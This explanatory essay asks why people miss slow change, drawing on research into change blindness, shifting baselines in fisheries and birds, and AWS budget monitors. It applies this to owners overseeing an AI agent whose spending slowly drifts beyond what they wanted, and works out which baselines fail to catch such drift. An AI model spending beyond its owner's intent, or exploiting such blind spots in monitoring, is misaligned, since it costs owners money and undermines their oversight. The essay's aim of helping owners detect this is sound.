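# Why people miss slow change, and whether owners would notice an AI agent's spending drift

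## What it takes to notice a slow change

An owner lets an AI agent, software that acts on the owner's behalf, spend about $200 a month on data, subscriptions and supplies for a small firm. The owner reads the first few bills closely, then only glances at later ones before paying them. The owner would probably question a sudden bill of $400, but might not question one that grows by four to six dollars a month, even though it would be over $300 by the end of the second year.

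Slow drift is a large change made of steps that are each too small to stand out. People often miss it, or see it and come to accept it. Psychologists have studied it in pictures, ecologists in fish stocks, and sociologists in the decisions that preceded the loss of two space shuttles. It matters for AI agents because owners delegate purchases partly so they can stop looking at them. If an agent's spending moved slowly away from what its owner wanted, would the owner notice?

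### A record, a comparison and a standard

To notice drift, an owner needs a record or memory of the earlier state, has to compare the present with it, and needs some standard for how large a difference matters. Any one of these can be missing. An owner who deletes old invoices has no record to compare with the new ones. Another files every invoice but never opens the folder, so makes no comparison. A third sees that the bill has risen by 60% but accepts the increase because they have no standard for how much is too much.

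Three well-known ideas fit onto this list. Change blindness is the failure to see a large change that is obvious once someone points it out. It concerns the comparison and perhaps the record too, since *Change blindness* (Simons and Rensink, 2005) calls it a failure "to retain and/or compare information from moment to moment". Shifting baseline syndrome concerns the record. *Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation* (Jones, Turvey and colleagues, 2020) describes it as a persistent downgrading of "normal" environmental conditions with each generation. Normalization of deviance concerns the standard, because an organization comes to treat repeated departures from its own standard as acceptable. In *System Effects*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan writes that everyone at NASA knew about the two technical problems behind the shuttle losses, and that what mattered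 was how they defined the risk.

Memory is an unreliable substitute for a written record. *A Comparative Analysis of Reference Price Models* (Briesch, Krishnamurthi and colleagues, 1997) cites a supermarket survey by Dickson and Sawyer in which 47% of shoppers recalled a price exactly, 32% gave an inexact estimate and 21% did not remember it at all. The same research found that recall was significantly worse after a delay, and an owner trying to remember a bill from eighteen months ago faces a much longer delay.

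Bad memory can exaggerate a rise instead of hiding it. In *Inflation Expectations, Learning and Supermarket Prices*, Cavallo, Cruces and Perez-Truglia (2017) found that people gave significant weight to their memories of price changes even with official inflation statistics in front of them. Cavallo explains in Neuroscience News' *Intermittent Attention and Poor Memory Shape Public Perceptions of Inflation* that people in Argentina tended to remember past prices as much lower than they had been, and so overestimated inflation. An owner who misremembered past spending this way would suspect drift where there was little or none.

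An agent's owner may never have had a usable record. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026), a study of people who use the agent OpenClaw, describes a user who discovered they had been "paying Sonnet rates for 48 heartbeats a day". Sonnet is one of Anthropic's AI models, and a heartbeat is a background check on whether the agent has anything scheduled. The user hadn't asked for any task that would explain the charge. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) likewise warns that people without budget tools may underestimate costs as they accumulate, though its evidence is anecdotal: colleagues who used up research budgets, and one student who accidentally used up a whole course's allowance.

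Simons and Rensink distinguish seeing a change as it happens from inferring, by checking the present against long-term memory, that something is now different. Owners don't see a monthly total change as it happens, so they can only infer that spending has drifted. They have to make the comparison deliberately, because nothing about a $260 bill reminds them that the bill was $200 a year earlier.

### Failure to notice and change of standard

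One owner may pay a $322 bill without complaint because they haven't noticed that anything has changed. Another may notice the change but pay without complaint because their standard for what is acceptable has shifted.

An owner who hasn't noticed the increase and an owner who has come to accept it both pay the bill, so the payment alone can't show which is which. Asking each owner what the agent cost at the start, before showing them any invoices, can. An owner who says "About $300, same as now" has failed to notice the change, while one who says "It was $200, but $322 seems normal these days" has changed their standard. Putting the old invoice beside the new one would help the first owner but do little for the second, who already knows both figures. The second would be better served by a limit written down at the beginning, along with the reason for it, so that they would have to make a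 deliberate decision to relax it.

The two can also occur together. An owner might notice each monthly increase, judge each one trivial, and miss the total because they never add them up.

A change of standard need not be a mistake, either. An owner who gets more work out of an agent than they expected may reasonably decide to pay more for it. The change is worrying when the owner never made that decision and simply got used to the higher spending.

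### Fixed and moving baselines

The baseline is the earlier state that an owner compares the present with. A fixed baseline is one the owner sets once and keeps, such as last January's spending or a written limit. A moving baseline follows recent experience, such as last month's spending or the average of the last few months.

There is some evidence that people judging prices from memory carry a moving baseline around with them. Briesch and colleagues compared five models of the "reference price", the figure against which a shopper judges whether a product is cheap or dear, using purchase records for peanut butter, liquid detergent, ground coffee and tissue. In all four categories the best model built the reference from the brand's own past prices, updating it at each purchase:

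new reference = *a* × old reference + (1 − *a*) × last price

Here *a* is the share of the old reference that survives each update. The study tested how well such models predict which brand people buy, not whether shoppers fail to notice a slow rise. Still, the formula lets us work out what a person with this kind of memory would experience during a slow rise.

If the owner's $200 monthly bill grows by 2% a month, the next bill is $204, the one after that is $208.08, and the 24th after the first is $200 × 1.02²⁴, or about $322. Those 24 increased bills total about $6,206, which is about $1,406 more than the $4,800 they would have cost at a steady $200.

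Now suppose the owner reacts whenever spending is at least 10% above the baseline. The 10% rule keeps the arithmetic simple and is not a finding about how people behave. The example also assumes perfectly smooth bills and, for the averages, a full year at $200 before the growth began.

| Baseline | Month checked | Spending | Baseline figure | Gap | When the owner reacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
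| Last month | 24 | $321.69 | $315.38 | 2.0% | Never |
| Average of last 3 months | 24 | $321.69 | $309.24 | 4.0% | Never |
| Average of last 12 months | 7 | $229.74 | $207.24 | 10.9% | Month 7 |
| Original $200 | 5 | $220.82 | $200.00 | 10.4% | Month 5 |

All four owners have accurate records, compare spending every month and apply the same 10% standard. They differ only in which past spending they compare against. The excess comes to about $62 by the time the owner with the fixed baseline reacts, and about $117 for the owner using the twelve-month average. The other two would still be paying in month 48, because the gap they see never reaches 10%. It is always 2% against last month and settles near 4% against the three-month average, which rises at the same rate as the spending.

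The shopper's formula gives the same pattern. When the price grows steadily at rate *g*, the reference eventually grows at rate *g* too, and the gap between them settles at *g* / (1 − *a*), where *a* is the share of the old reference kept at each monthly update. With 2% growth and half of the old reference kept each month, the gap settles at 4%. For the gap to exceed 10% at the same growth rate, the shopper would have to keep more than four-fifths of the old reference each month.

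Each moving baseline has a limit below which spending can drift upward indefinitely without the owner reacting. Under the 10% rule, the limit is about 4.9% a month for the three-month average, which compounds to almost 80% a year, and a little under 1.5% a month for the twelve-month average, which is still nearly 20% a year. The twelve-month average did well in the table partly because the 2% drift was above its limit. At 1% a month, spending would settle at around 6.6% above the average and the owner would never react, whereas an owner comparing with the original $200 would react in month 10.

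An owner who reacted to any 1% difference would catch the 2% growth in the first month, even when comparing only with last month's bill. But because real bills vary, this owner would also react to a slightly busy week or an annual renewal, and might soon stop opening the alerts. Factory quality control detects small, persistent shifts by adding up the departures from a target over time instead of judging each reading alone. If the owner does this with a target of $200 a month, the total excess passes $100 in month 7, before any single bill has reached $230.

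### Baselines in real spending monitors

Commercial software already lets customers choose between these baselines. Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computing power, and its customers, like an agent's owner, can run up charges without anyone approving each one. AWS's *Budget methods* describes three ways to set the amount that triggers an alert. A fixed budget keeps the same amount every period. A planned budget follows a schedule the customer sets in advance. An auto-adjusting budget recalculates the amount each period from past or forecast spending, and it is a moving baseline when it uses past spending. According to AWS's *HistoricalOptions*, the moving average for a monthly budget can cover at most twelve months, so the third row of the table shows about the longest period this method can look back over.

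Hackney Council, a local authority in London, uses the shorter version. Its *Auto-adjusting AWS Budget Alerts* explains that a program runs on the first of each month and sets the alert limit to the average of the past three months' spending, so that the limit "remains relevant". The council does not add a 10% margin. Spending that grew by 2% a month would therefore exceed the limit every month, always by about 4%. The council would get an email each time, but the overshoot would be the same in month 24 as in month 4, so its size would not show that the bill had risen by 61% since the start.

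Auto-adjusting budgets are still useful, because a moving baseline is good for catching spikes. AWS (2022) recommended them for that purpose, as a complement to a customer's existing budgets. They are a problem when an owner relies on them alone.

It is unclear whether more sophisticated software closes the gap. AWS also sells Cost Anomaly Detection, which uses machine learning to flag unusual spending and, according to AWS, can account for seasonality and "natural growth" to reduce false alarms. AWS promised at launch that the tool would detect continuous cost increases as well as one-time spikes. *What AWS Cost Anomaly Detection is good at*, a review on the blog of the technology company Classmethod, lists small, gradual increases as a weakness because the tool judges each case by its deviation from past patterns. The reviewer infers this from the tool's design and says only that such increases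 "might not" register. Neither this inference nor AWS's promise is a test of the tool. The reviewer's reasoning does match the arithmetic above, and a tool that treats steady growth as natural has some reason not to flag a steady 2% increase.

### When the drift is wanted

The owner wants some growth in spending. The firm may take on more customers, the agent may get more work, or suppliers may raise their prices. If prices in general rose by 3% a year, the original $200 of purchases would cost about $212 after two years. That leaves roughly $110 of the $322 bill to explain, and there might be a good reason for it.

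Customers can build expected growth into the baseline. When AWS (2019) introduced planned budgets, one of its examples was a budget that rises 10% each quarter to match the customer's growth forecast. This is a sensible way to avoid pointless alerts, but it can also hide drift. Growth of 2% a month is only about 6.1% a quarter, so an agent whose spending drifted up at that rate for no good reason would stay within the budget its owner had already approved.

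A difference from the baseline is therefore a reason to look, not proof of a fault. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) takes this approach to a purchasing agent that, over a quarter, repeatedly accepts unusually narrow margins from newly discovered suppliers compared with earlier kinds of supplier. It proposes lowering the amount the agent may commit on its own, or requiring human review for new suppliers. Either change gives a person a chance to find out what is going on.

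A flat monthly total can also hide waste. An agent could spend exactly $200 every month while a growing share went on things the owner had no use for or had already bought. The *Agent Money Benchmark* (2026) tested how AI models handle payments, and repeat charges and prices above the listed one accounted for 112 of the 141 scam events it recorded. A monthly total would not necessarily reveal either. The benchmark recommends checking receipts for the same item and comparing each quote with the list price. An owner can compare prices on the day of purchase, without remembering earlier spending.

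## Gradual changes in pictures and faces

People watching a picture change gradually in an experiment miss a great deal, even though the change happens in front of them while they are looking for it. Their task appears easier than that of an owner with a pile of monthly bills. The psychologists who run these experiments know exactly what changed, how far and how fast, and they can question viewers seconds later.

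### Changes hidden by an interruption

Most research on change blindness concerns sudden changes, not slow ones. In the 1990s the psychologists Rensink, O'Regan and Clark devised the flicker task, in which a photograph and an altered copy alternate on a screen, with a blank of about a tenth of a second between them, until the viewer finds the difference. Simons and Ambinder (2005), in *Change Blindness: Theory and Consequences*, report that viewers often need dozens of alternations to notice a change as large as an aeroplane engine vanishing, even though they know something is changing.

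Simons and Levin ran a similar experiment on pedestrians. An experimenter started talking to a pedestrian, two people carrying a door walked between them, and a second experimenter took the first one's place while the door hid them. About half the pedestrians kept talking without noticing the switch.

These changes would be easy to see without the interruption. When one part of an otherwise still scene changes abruptly, the sudden difference in light there produces a signal much like motion, which psychologists call a transient. The transient draws the viewer's attention to the change. A blank screen alters the light everywhere at once, so no spot stands out and the viewer has to search the picture piece by piece. The door had the same effect because it blocked the pedestrians' view during the swap.

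Viewers can miss a change even when the interruption doesn't cover it. *Change blindness in the absence of a visual disruption* (Simons, Franconeri and Reimer, 2000) describes experiments in which a few shapes flashed up elsewhere in the picture, like mud hitting a windscreen, just as the change took place. The changing object stayed visible, but viewers often missed the change because the shapes had drawn their attention away.

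### Slow changes in full view

Simons and colleagues tested researchers' assumption that a change would always draw attention if nothing distracted the viewer. They used changes too gradual to produce a strong transient (a sudden visual signal). They made altered copies of photographs of natural scenes, adding or removing an object for the first experiment and changing the colour of an object or region for the second. Both versions looked like ordinary photographs, so nobody could identify the altered one by an odd appearance.

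The researchers first checked that the changes were big enough to see. Nine people looked at each original picture for a quarter of a second before the altered copy replaced it with no gap. They clicked on the right place for 97% of the added or removed objects and 92% of the colour changes.

In the first experiment, 11 people watched each photograph dissolve into its altered copy over 12 seconds. They knew that an object would appear or disappear and had to find it. Another 13 people saw the original for 11.25 seconds, a blank grey screen for a quarter of a second, and then the altered copy. Everyone clicked where they thought the change was, and a click within about a centimetre counted as correct. The dissolve group found 64.3% of the changes and the blank-screen group found 57.4%, a difference that was not statistically significant. So people searching an uninterrupted picture missed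 about a third of the gradual changes, although nearly everyone sees the same changes when they are sudden.

Even 64.3% may overstate how well viewers detect gradual change. A chimney that is halfway through fading in is transparent, unlike chimneys in ordinary photographs, so a viewer could notice the oddity without noticing the change. Colours don't have this problem, because every shade between the first and the last is plausible. When Simons and colleagues repeated the experiment with colours, using 12 people in each group, viewers found 31% of the gradual changes and 41% of those that happened across a blank screen, even though such interruptions normally cause change blindness.

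That difference only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049). The evidence for the reversal between objects and colours is stronger (p = 0.009). The two conditions should also be compared with care, because a viewer who looks just before and just after the blank sees the whole difference, while one who glances twice during a dissolve sees only part of it. Similarly, an owner who compares a bill with last month's sees only part of a longer drift in spending.

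Lucky clicks inflate all these figures. A separate group, who saw only one picture from each pair and guessed what would change, were right for 16.1% of the objects and 20% of the colours. If viewers who missed a change still clicked in the right place that often, the share of gradual colour changes they really saw falls from 31% to about 14%, and the 41% falls to about 26%. For objects, the corrected figures are 57% and 49%. The correction is rough because viewers were also better at detecting the colour changes that were easy to guess.

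Simons and colleagues suspect that the two groups of viewers approached the task differently. People who expect a blank screen know they will have to remember the picture, so they study it. Those who watch a continuous scene may trust that any visible change will catch their eye, so they don't try to memorize anything. One woman in a pilot study stopped relying on this partway through. She looked hard at the start of each film, shut her eyes until it had finished, and then compared the final picture with what she remembered, which gave her a fixed baseline.

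Simons and Ambinder report that people vastly overestimate their ability to detect changes, especially unexpected ones, because they assume that important events automatically draw attention.

### Faces and cartoons

People pay more attention to faces than to objects such as chimneys, so a changing face might be harder to miss. David, Laloyaux and colleagues (2006), in *Change blindness to gradual changes in facial expressions*, tested this by gradually altering an expression in a realistic scene. Only 15% of observers saw the gradual change within a single trial, and detection was about three times as high when the change came with an interruption. Observers still detected changes to faces more often than colour changes in other objects in the same scene. Knowledge of a scene also matters. Simons and Ambinder cite a study in which experts on American football were better than novices at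 spotting meaningful changes in pictures of the game.

David and colleagues' observers improved on later trials, which points to a practical difficulty with such experiments, that people know to look for a slow change once researchers have asked about one. Frey, Koenig and colleagues (2024) designed a procedure to avoid this problem in *A novel, semi-automatic procedure for generating slow change blindness stimuli*.

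The researchers start with a cartoon that has a large coloured area near the centre, such as a car, and make two versions, one with a yellow car and one with an orange car. A computer script blends the first version into the second over 192 frames, which takes 16 seconds, and holds the picture still for two seconds at each end. Most of the videos also contain one to three quick changes that take a second each, such as a rocket tilting the other way. These give viewers something to find, so the researchers can ask after every video whether anything changed without hinting that the car did.

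Viewers knew that features of the picture might change and that they should look for changes. Frey and colleagues counted any mention of a change in the slowly changing area as a detection, even if the viewer didn't mention its colour.

| What each person watched | People | Slow changes reported | Quick changes reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| One video | 923 | 12% | 44% |
| Five videos in a row | 82 | 0.7% | 58% |
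| Five videos, with a mark to look at before and after the change | 50 | 0.4% | 53% |
| Three videos with no quick changes | 58 | 2.3% | None shown |

The two rates below 1% are less general than they look, because the researchers based the videos for those experiments on ones in which nobody had noticed the slow change earlier. The 12% comes from the full set of 55 videos, so it is the fairer estimate. It covers a wide range, with viewers noticing larger colour changes more often. Almost nobody noticed yellow turning to orange, while about a quarter of viewers noticed blue turning to yellow. Simons and colleagues had found no link between the size of a colour change and how often people noticed it.

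Frey and colleagues took three videos in which no viewer had reported a slow change from yellow to orange, and sped the change up. Nearly 80% of a new group reported the faster change, so the two colors are different enough to tell apart.

Practice didn't help either, unlike in David and colleagues' study. The few people who reported a slow change in one video never reported a second, and detection was no better in later videos than in earlier ones.

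These rates are much lower than those Simons and colleagues found. One likely reason is that Simons and colleagues told people what kind of change to look for and made them click on an answer every time, while Frey and colleagues asked an open question, which people could answer by describing the rocket. If so, the share of people who miss a slow change depends a good deal on what they think they are looking for. An owner who opens a bill to check for duplicate charges could likewise miss a gradual rise in the total.

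### Why viewers miss the change

A slow change produces no strong, sudden visual signal to draw the viewer's attention to the right spot. This explains why people don't see the change as it happens, but not why they fail to work it out afterwards. By the end of the video the car is orange, so anyone who remembers that it was yellow could infer that it changed.

Psychologists have proposed several explanations for this second failure:

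- **Overwriting.** Each new view replaces the memory of the one before. By the end the viewer remembers an orange car and has nothing to compare it with.
- **Failure to compare.** The viewer remembers both the yellow car and the orange one but never sets one against the other.
- **Serial dependence.** What people see now is pulled towards what they saw moments ago. The orange car looks yellower than it is, so there seems to be less of a change to notice.

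The explanations can be true together, but they predict different answers when viewers are asked about the colours they saw. If overwriting is right, viewers should recognize the final colour but not the first. If viewers fail to compare the two colours, they should still be able to pick out both from others. If serial dependence is right, they should misjudge the final colour itself.

Evidence for overwriting comes from an experiment by Hollingworth and Henderson, which Berberian, Chambaron-Ginhac and Cleeremans (2010) summarize in *Action blindness in response to gradual changes*. A scene turned one degree at a time, with a short blank between views, and half the participants still hadn't noticed after 48 degrees. Sometimes the scene jumped back to its starting position after viewers had missed a turn of 20 or 30 degrees, and most of them noticed the jump. If they had still remembered the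 original view, the scene would have matched their memory after the jump. Their memory seems to have updated as the scene turned, as a moving baseline would.

The best evidence that people miss changes because they fail to compare what they saw before and after comes from sudden changes. Simons and Ambinder cite work by Mitroff, Simons and Levin in which people who had missed a change could still recognize both the old object and the new one more often than chance. The same may not hold for slow changes, in which the viewer sees dozens of intermediate states.

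#### What viewers remember after a slow change

*Memory representations during slow change blindness* (Frey, Koenig and colleagues, 2024) reports three experiments and two follow-ups, all run online, with about 1,100 participants in total. After 100 practice trials with still pictures, each participant watched one 20-second cartoon in which a large area usually changed colour slowly. A cover then hid the area or the whole picture, and a recorded voice named the area. When the cover lifted, the area had its first colour, its last colour or some other colour, and the participant had to say whether it was the same as just before the cover appeared.

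The researchers used two kinds of cover to test two kinds of memory. People keep a detailed visual memory very briefly after a picture disappears. A plain grey cover leaves that memory intact, but a busy cartoon cover erases it, so people have to rely on a longer-lasting memory.

With the grey cover, people said "same" more often to the last colour than to the first. They remembered recent colours fairly precisely, as overwriting predicts. With the cartoon cover, they accepted the first and last colours about equally often but tended to reject a very different colour, such as blue after a change from yellow to orange, so they were not simply guessing. The difference between the covers was statistically significant in the first experiment (p = 0.018) but not in the second (p = 0.124), although it was in the same direction.

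In a follow-up, people also accepted the colour from halfway through the change, which was evidence against the idea that the longer-lasting memory held both the beginning and the end. The third experiment showed people an area that stayed the same colour throughout. After the cartoon cover, they were about as likely to accept a similar colour that had never appeared as the real one, so the longer-lasting memory was too coarse to tell similar colours apart.

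Frey and colleagues conclude that a comparison might not have helped these viewers. Their precise memory faded too fast to include the start of the change, and their lasting memory was too vague to tell the start from the end. In the second experiment, 96.6% of people did not report the slow change, even though they had just answered a question about the area that had changed.

The researchers also propose testing slow changes between colours different enough that even a coarse memory could tell them apart. If coarse memory is the problem, people should notice these changes. If they still miss them, failure to compare becomes the better explanation.

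In the same team's earlier videos, about three-quarters of viewers failed to report a slow change from blue to yellow, although people in the memory study could usually reject a colour from the other side of the colour wheel. This suggests that some viewers could have told the two colours apart but never compared them. The evidence is only tentative because nobody tested those viewers' memories, and someone who has just watched every shade between blue and yellow may remember a blur of them instead of the first or last colour.

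#### Faces that look younger than they are

Manassi and Whitney (2022), in *Illusion of visual stability through active perceptual serial dependence*, used faces to test whether people misperceive the present itself, which the memory study was not designed to show. Online participants watched a face age smoothly for 30 seconds and then saw a still picture of the old face for five seconds. They learned that they had to judge its age only when the still appeared. Each person did this once, and each group had about 45 people.

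People who saw only the still picture judged the face to be 25.5 years old on average, while those who had watched it age judged the same picture to be 20.2. The effect also worked in reverse, as a young face that people rated at 13 on its own was rated at 18.4 after a film in which an older face grew younger. People's ratings of the two still pictures were 12.5 years apart, so watching the film shifted their judgments a little over 40% of the way back to the age of the face at the start. The shift was 28% when the pictures were clear and rose to as much as 48% when the researchers added visual noise.

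Manassi and Whitney also checked that people weren't just giving answers nearer the middle of the range. They used a face from the middle of the film's age range, which people judged to be 20.5 years old when they saw it on its own. People judged it to be 19.1 after a film that started with the young face and 22.1 after one that started with the old face. This pull toward the starting face was still there when 15 seconds passed between the film and the picture. It weakened when the face aged in a few large steps, so the smoothness of the change mattered.

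Unlike the other accounts, serial dependence involves an error about the present view. Someone who has overwritten an earlier view, or never compared it with the present one, can still see the present one correctly, but Manassi and Whitney's participants misjudged a face on the screen in front of them.

Serial dependence probably doesn't fully explain why people miss slow change, though. A face that people judge to be 20.2 is still some seven years older than the one at the start of the film, which leaves plenty of change to notice. People in the survey also estimated the face's age but weren't asked whether it had changed, so the results don't show how many missed the ageing. *Serial dependence as a mechanism involved in slow change blindness* (Frey and Whitney, 2024) comes closer to measuring what people see during a change. Observers watched two slowly changing stimuli that were out of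 step with each other, continuously judged how alike they were, and overestimated the similarity. The work is a conference abstract that gives no figures, and Frey and Whitney say only that the result "may provide evidence" for serial dependence in slow change blindness.

The evidence on colours is mixed. People in the memory study accepted the halfway colour as readily as the final one, which would make sense if they were averaging the colours they had seen over time. But the result would be much the same if their memory were so coarse that they also accepted colours that never appeared.

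### Adjusting to a change without reporting it

People can keep up with a change that they don't report. Berberian and colleagues showed 45 students a pattern of 12 dots for five seconds, removed it, and asked them to rebuild it with a computer mouse. Each student did this 16 times. For 15 students, the pattern stayed the same. For the other 30, it turned by two degrees each time, ending 30 degrees from where it started. The experimenters told half of this second group that the pattern would not change, and the rest to expect a different pattern each time.

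Of the 15 students who expected no change, 11 reported none. Yet this group's drawings turned by about 23 degrees over the session, compared with less than one degree among students whose pattern stayed the same. The students who missed the change turned their drawings about as much as those who reported one. Afterwards the experimenters showed the first pattern again, followed directly by the one turned by 30 degrees, and everyone saw a difference.

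The experimenters also showed the students five patterns, three of which had appeared at the beginning, middle and end of the session, and asked which they had seen. Each of the 11 students who had missed the change chose just one. Three picked the first pattern, four the middle one and four the last. Their confidence averaged 2.2 on a scale from 0 to 3. Similarly, an owner who missed a drift in spending might confidently name a "usual" monthly bill that was only one of many different bills from the past two years.

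Berberian and colleagues take the turning drawings as a sign that people adapt to changes unconsciously. A simpler explanation is that the students were copying a pattern they had seen moments earlier, so their drawings would turn along with it even if they had no hidden sense of the change. The researchers also found that students copying a turning pattern remained less accurate than the others, even after allowing for the rotation. That could reflect hidden sensitivity to the change, or a turning pattern may just be harder to learn. The drawings do show that a person's behaviour can follow a slow change most of the way while the person reports that everything is the same.

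All 15 students who expected a different pattern each time said that the pattern had changed, but only two recognized the change as a rotation. This is limited evidence that a warning helps, because the students could say the pattern had changed just by repeating what the experimenters had told them.

In a second, stricter experiment, another 15 students copied a pattern 30 times, and it rotated half the time. They knew that it might change, and after each attempt they had to say whether it had. They reported a change 14% of the time, whether or not the pattern had rotated. At the end, every student said that some of the dots had moved and none mentioned a rotation, although their drawings had turned by about 22 degrees.

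The warning in this experiment did not help people tell a small step from no step. Similarly, an owner with only a general suspicion of drift could query ordinary months as often as months when spending had crept up. The students had no trouble telling the first and last patterns apart once they saw them one after the other.

### From seconds to months

Most of the changes in these experiments took between 12 and 30 seconds, though the dot patterns turned over a session of about 40 minutes. None of the experiments measured whether people notice a change over months, and some of the explanations can't apply to changes that slow. The precise visual memory in Frey and colleagues' study is fleeting, and Manassi and Whitney tested the influence of earlier images over gaps of no more than 15 seconds. A bill also has a number printed on it. An owner may forget that last year's figure was $200, but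 a lower previous bill will not make $322 look like $300.

Failure to compare is the explanation that applies most naturally to spending drift. It requires only that a person has both the earlier and later states available and doesn't compare them, however long the change takes. The misplaced trust that an important change will attract attention could also apply. Francesca Gino and Max Bazerman later drew on this research to argue that people are slower to object to misconduct that grows gradually.

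The viewers couldn't rewind the video to see the yellow car again, but an owner can usually find last January's invoice. If the owner looks at it, slow drift in spending should be easier to catch than a slow change in a picture.

The viewers also lost nothing by missing the change. Simons and colleagues gave their participants course credit or about $6 to $7, and Manassi and Whitney paid 20 cents for a survey that took about a minute. An owner loses money every month that drift goes unnoticed, which might make them look harder. Frey and colleagues acknowledge that their own viewers might have caught more of the slow changes if they had tried harder. Viewers had no opinion about what colour the car ought to be, so the experiments can't show how someone comes to accept a change they have noticed.

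## Fish stocks and the shifting baseline

An owner who has forgotten last January's bill can look it up, but a bookkeeper who took over the accounts in June may never think to check, because as far as they know the bill has always been about this size. Ecologists have studied the same problem for three decades, mostly among people who fish.

### Pauly's argument

In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly published a one-page essay called "Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries". *Shifting baseline syndrome* (Soga and Gaston, 2018) summarizes his argument that fishers and marine scientists tend to treat the fish stocks they found at the start of their careers as the natural state of the sea and judge later changes against it. When they retire, their successors do the same with the fish that are left.

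Suppose a stock of 1,000 tonnes shrinks by 2% a year, and three scientists monitor it one after another for 30 years each.

| Scientist | Stock at start of career | Stock at end of career | Decline during career | Decline since the beginning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,000 tonnes | 545 tonnes | 45% | 45% |
| Second | 545 tonnes | 298 tonnes | 45% | 70% |
| Third | 298 tonnes | 162 tonnes | 45% | 84% |

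Each of the three scientists correctly reports a 45% decline. But if the third persuades the government to restore the stock to its level at the start of their own career, the target will be 298 tonnes, less than a third of the original stock. Unlike the moving averages that some spending monitors use, this baseline stays fixed for a whole career and then drops when a new scientist takes over.

Alleway, Klein and colleagues (2023) write in *The shifting baseline syndrome as a connective concept* that Pauly pointed to astronomy and oceanography as fields that make good use of very old observations. They also found a forerunner of his idea in a 1903 report by H. C. Dannevig, an Australian fisheries official, on whether fishers thought the supply of Murray cod was the same as before or falling. Dannevig described a "remarkable evenness in the gradual change of opinion from the younger to the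 older". He took this as evidence that the cod were declining, not that the younger fishers were mistaken. Each fisher may have answered accurately but compared the supply with a different earlier time.

### Never knowing and forgetting

Researchers distinguish two ways people lose track of past conditions. In generational amnesia, younger people never learn what conditions were like before their time. In personal amnesia, people who lived through a change update their memories and come to believe things were always as they are now. An older colleague could correct generational amnesia by describing the past, but not if that colleague had personal amnesia.

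The conservation scientist Sarah Papworth and colleagues proposed a test for generational and personal amnesia in 2009. The environment must have changed, and people's beliefs about the past must differ in a way that matches the change. To show generational amnesia, researchers need an independent record of the past and a younger group whose account matches that record less closely than the older group's. To show personal amnesia, they need people who were there throughout, describe the present correctly and still say that nothing has changed.

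The most direct evidence of personal amnesia would come from asking the same people about their surroundings at the start of a change and again years later. That takes a long time, and the studies below instead compare people of different ages or levels of experience.

### Three generations of fishers

In an early field study included in Soga and Gaston's review, Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues (2005) surveyed 108 fishers from three generations in Mexico's Gulf of California, where fish populations had fallen steeply over about 60 years. The oldest fishers named five times as many species that had gone from plentiful to depleted as the youngest did, and four times as many depleted fishing sites. On their best day ever, old fishers had caught up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper, a large predatory fish, as young fishers had on theirs. Few young fishers realized that large species had ever been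 common, although people still alive could remember it.

These results bear on different halves of Papworth's test. The lists of depleted species and sites show what people believed about the past, while the best catches are evidence about the fish. The best catches exaggerate the decline somewhat, because fishers with longer careers have had more chances of an exceptional day, but that alone seems unlikely to produce a 25-fold gap.

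The evidence for the decline in fish stocks may not be independent of fishers' memories. Soga and Gaston say that fishery resources in the upper Gulf fell by at least 60% over 50 years. *Shifting environmental and cognitive baselines in the upper Gulf of California* (2008) gives the same figure, based on the knowledge of 49 local fishers. If Soga and Gaston took their figure from that paper, fishers' memories are the source of both the decline figure and the evidence that some fishers have forgotten the decline. Sáenz-Arroyo's team published a separate reassessment of the Gulf grouper that also drew on naturalists' observations and reports from outside the scientific journals.

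A later study, *Quantifying Species Abundance Trends in the Northern Gulf of California*, found the same age pattern, with older fishers reporting a larger relative decline since 1970 than younger ones.

Researchers in the Raja Ampat islands of eastern Indonesia had little historical data, so they asked more than 200 fishers to rate the abundance of 44 species as high, medium or low in each past decade, according to the magazine Current Conservation. Younger fishers recalled less abundance than older ones, which Soga and Gaston count as evidence of shifting baseline syndrome. When two fishers disagree about how common a fish was in the same decade, at least one is wrong, but the interviews alone can't show which.

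*Local Ecological Knowledge and Scientific Data Reveal Overexploitation by Multigear Artisanal Fisheries* (2014) reports that in Arraial do Cabo, on the coast of Brazil, 73% of the older fishers who used beach seines (nets hauled in from the shore) said that people had overfished a particular species of shark. Beginners thought the shark was naturally rare there, so they had no reason to ask why it was scarce. Meanwhile, some fish that earlier fishers had ignored or used only as bait had become the main catch.

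### When the older generation is wrong

Studies like these usually treat older people as the better witnesses, but their memories are not always reliable. *Perceptions of trends in Seychelles artisanal trap fisheries* explains that people judge how often something happened partly by how easily they can remember an example, so pleasant or unusual events seem more frequent than they were. A fisher who vividly recalls a few huge catches may overestimate an ordinary day's catch from the same years, which would make the decline since then look worse than it was. Similarly, Argentinian shoppers who remembered past prices as lower than they were overestimated inflation.

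The answer can also depend on what researchers ask. In *How Fishers Count*, Daw describes a stock assessment in Seychelles, based on interviews with fishers, which indicated that the stocks were overexploited even though the same fishers believed otherwise. Daw points to a difference in how fishers and researchers thought fish populations and catch rates work, so the disagreement need not involve faulty memory. *Fishers' Perceptions of Fishing Dynamics and Socio-environmental Threats in Coastal Protected Areas* (2026) likewise cautions that people who perceive a change differently may still have the same knowledge of it, as when an old fisher and a young one agree on the facts but disagree about how bad they are.

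People sometimes remember slow change well. *Telling the same story* (2021) compared fishers' accounts from a long-established Brazilian fishing village with records of the fish brought ashore there. Both showed large, valuable species giving way to cheaper and more abundant ones. However, the average position of the catch in the food chain, a common summary measure, did not fall. Anyone watching only that average would have missed a change that the fishers could describe, much as an owner who checks only a flat monthly total can miss growing waste.

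### Birds and the people who count them

British birds allow a better test, because long-running surveys provide the independent record that many of the fishing studies lack. Papworth and colleagues questioned residents of a rural Yorkshire village and found that younger people were less aware than older ones of how common bird species had changed over the previous 20 years. But in *Village bird study highlights loss of wildlife knowledge from one generation*, Imperial College London's press release for their 2009 paper, one of the researchers warns that memories can become distorted over time and that nothing replaces long-term independent monitoring.

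Jones and colleagues ran a larger version in 2020. They used online questionnaires to ask 330 people about long-term changes in 10 UK bird species, and compared each person's answers with monitoring data. Older participants' views of the past agreed significantly better with the data than younger participants' did. The study meets both halves of Papworth's test, and it uses monitoring data rather than people's memories to establish that the birds had changed.

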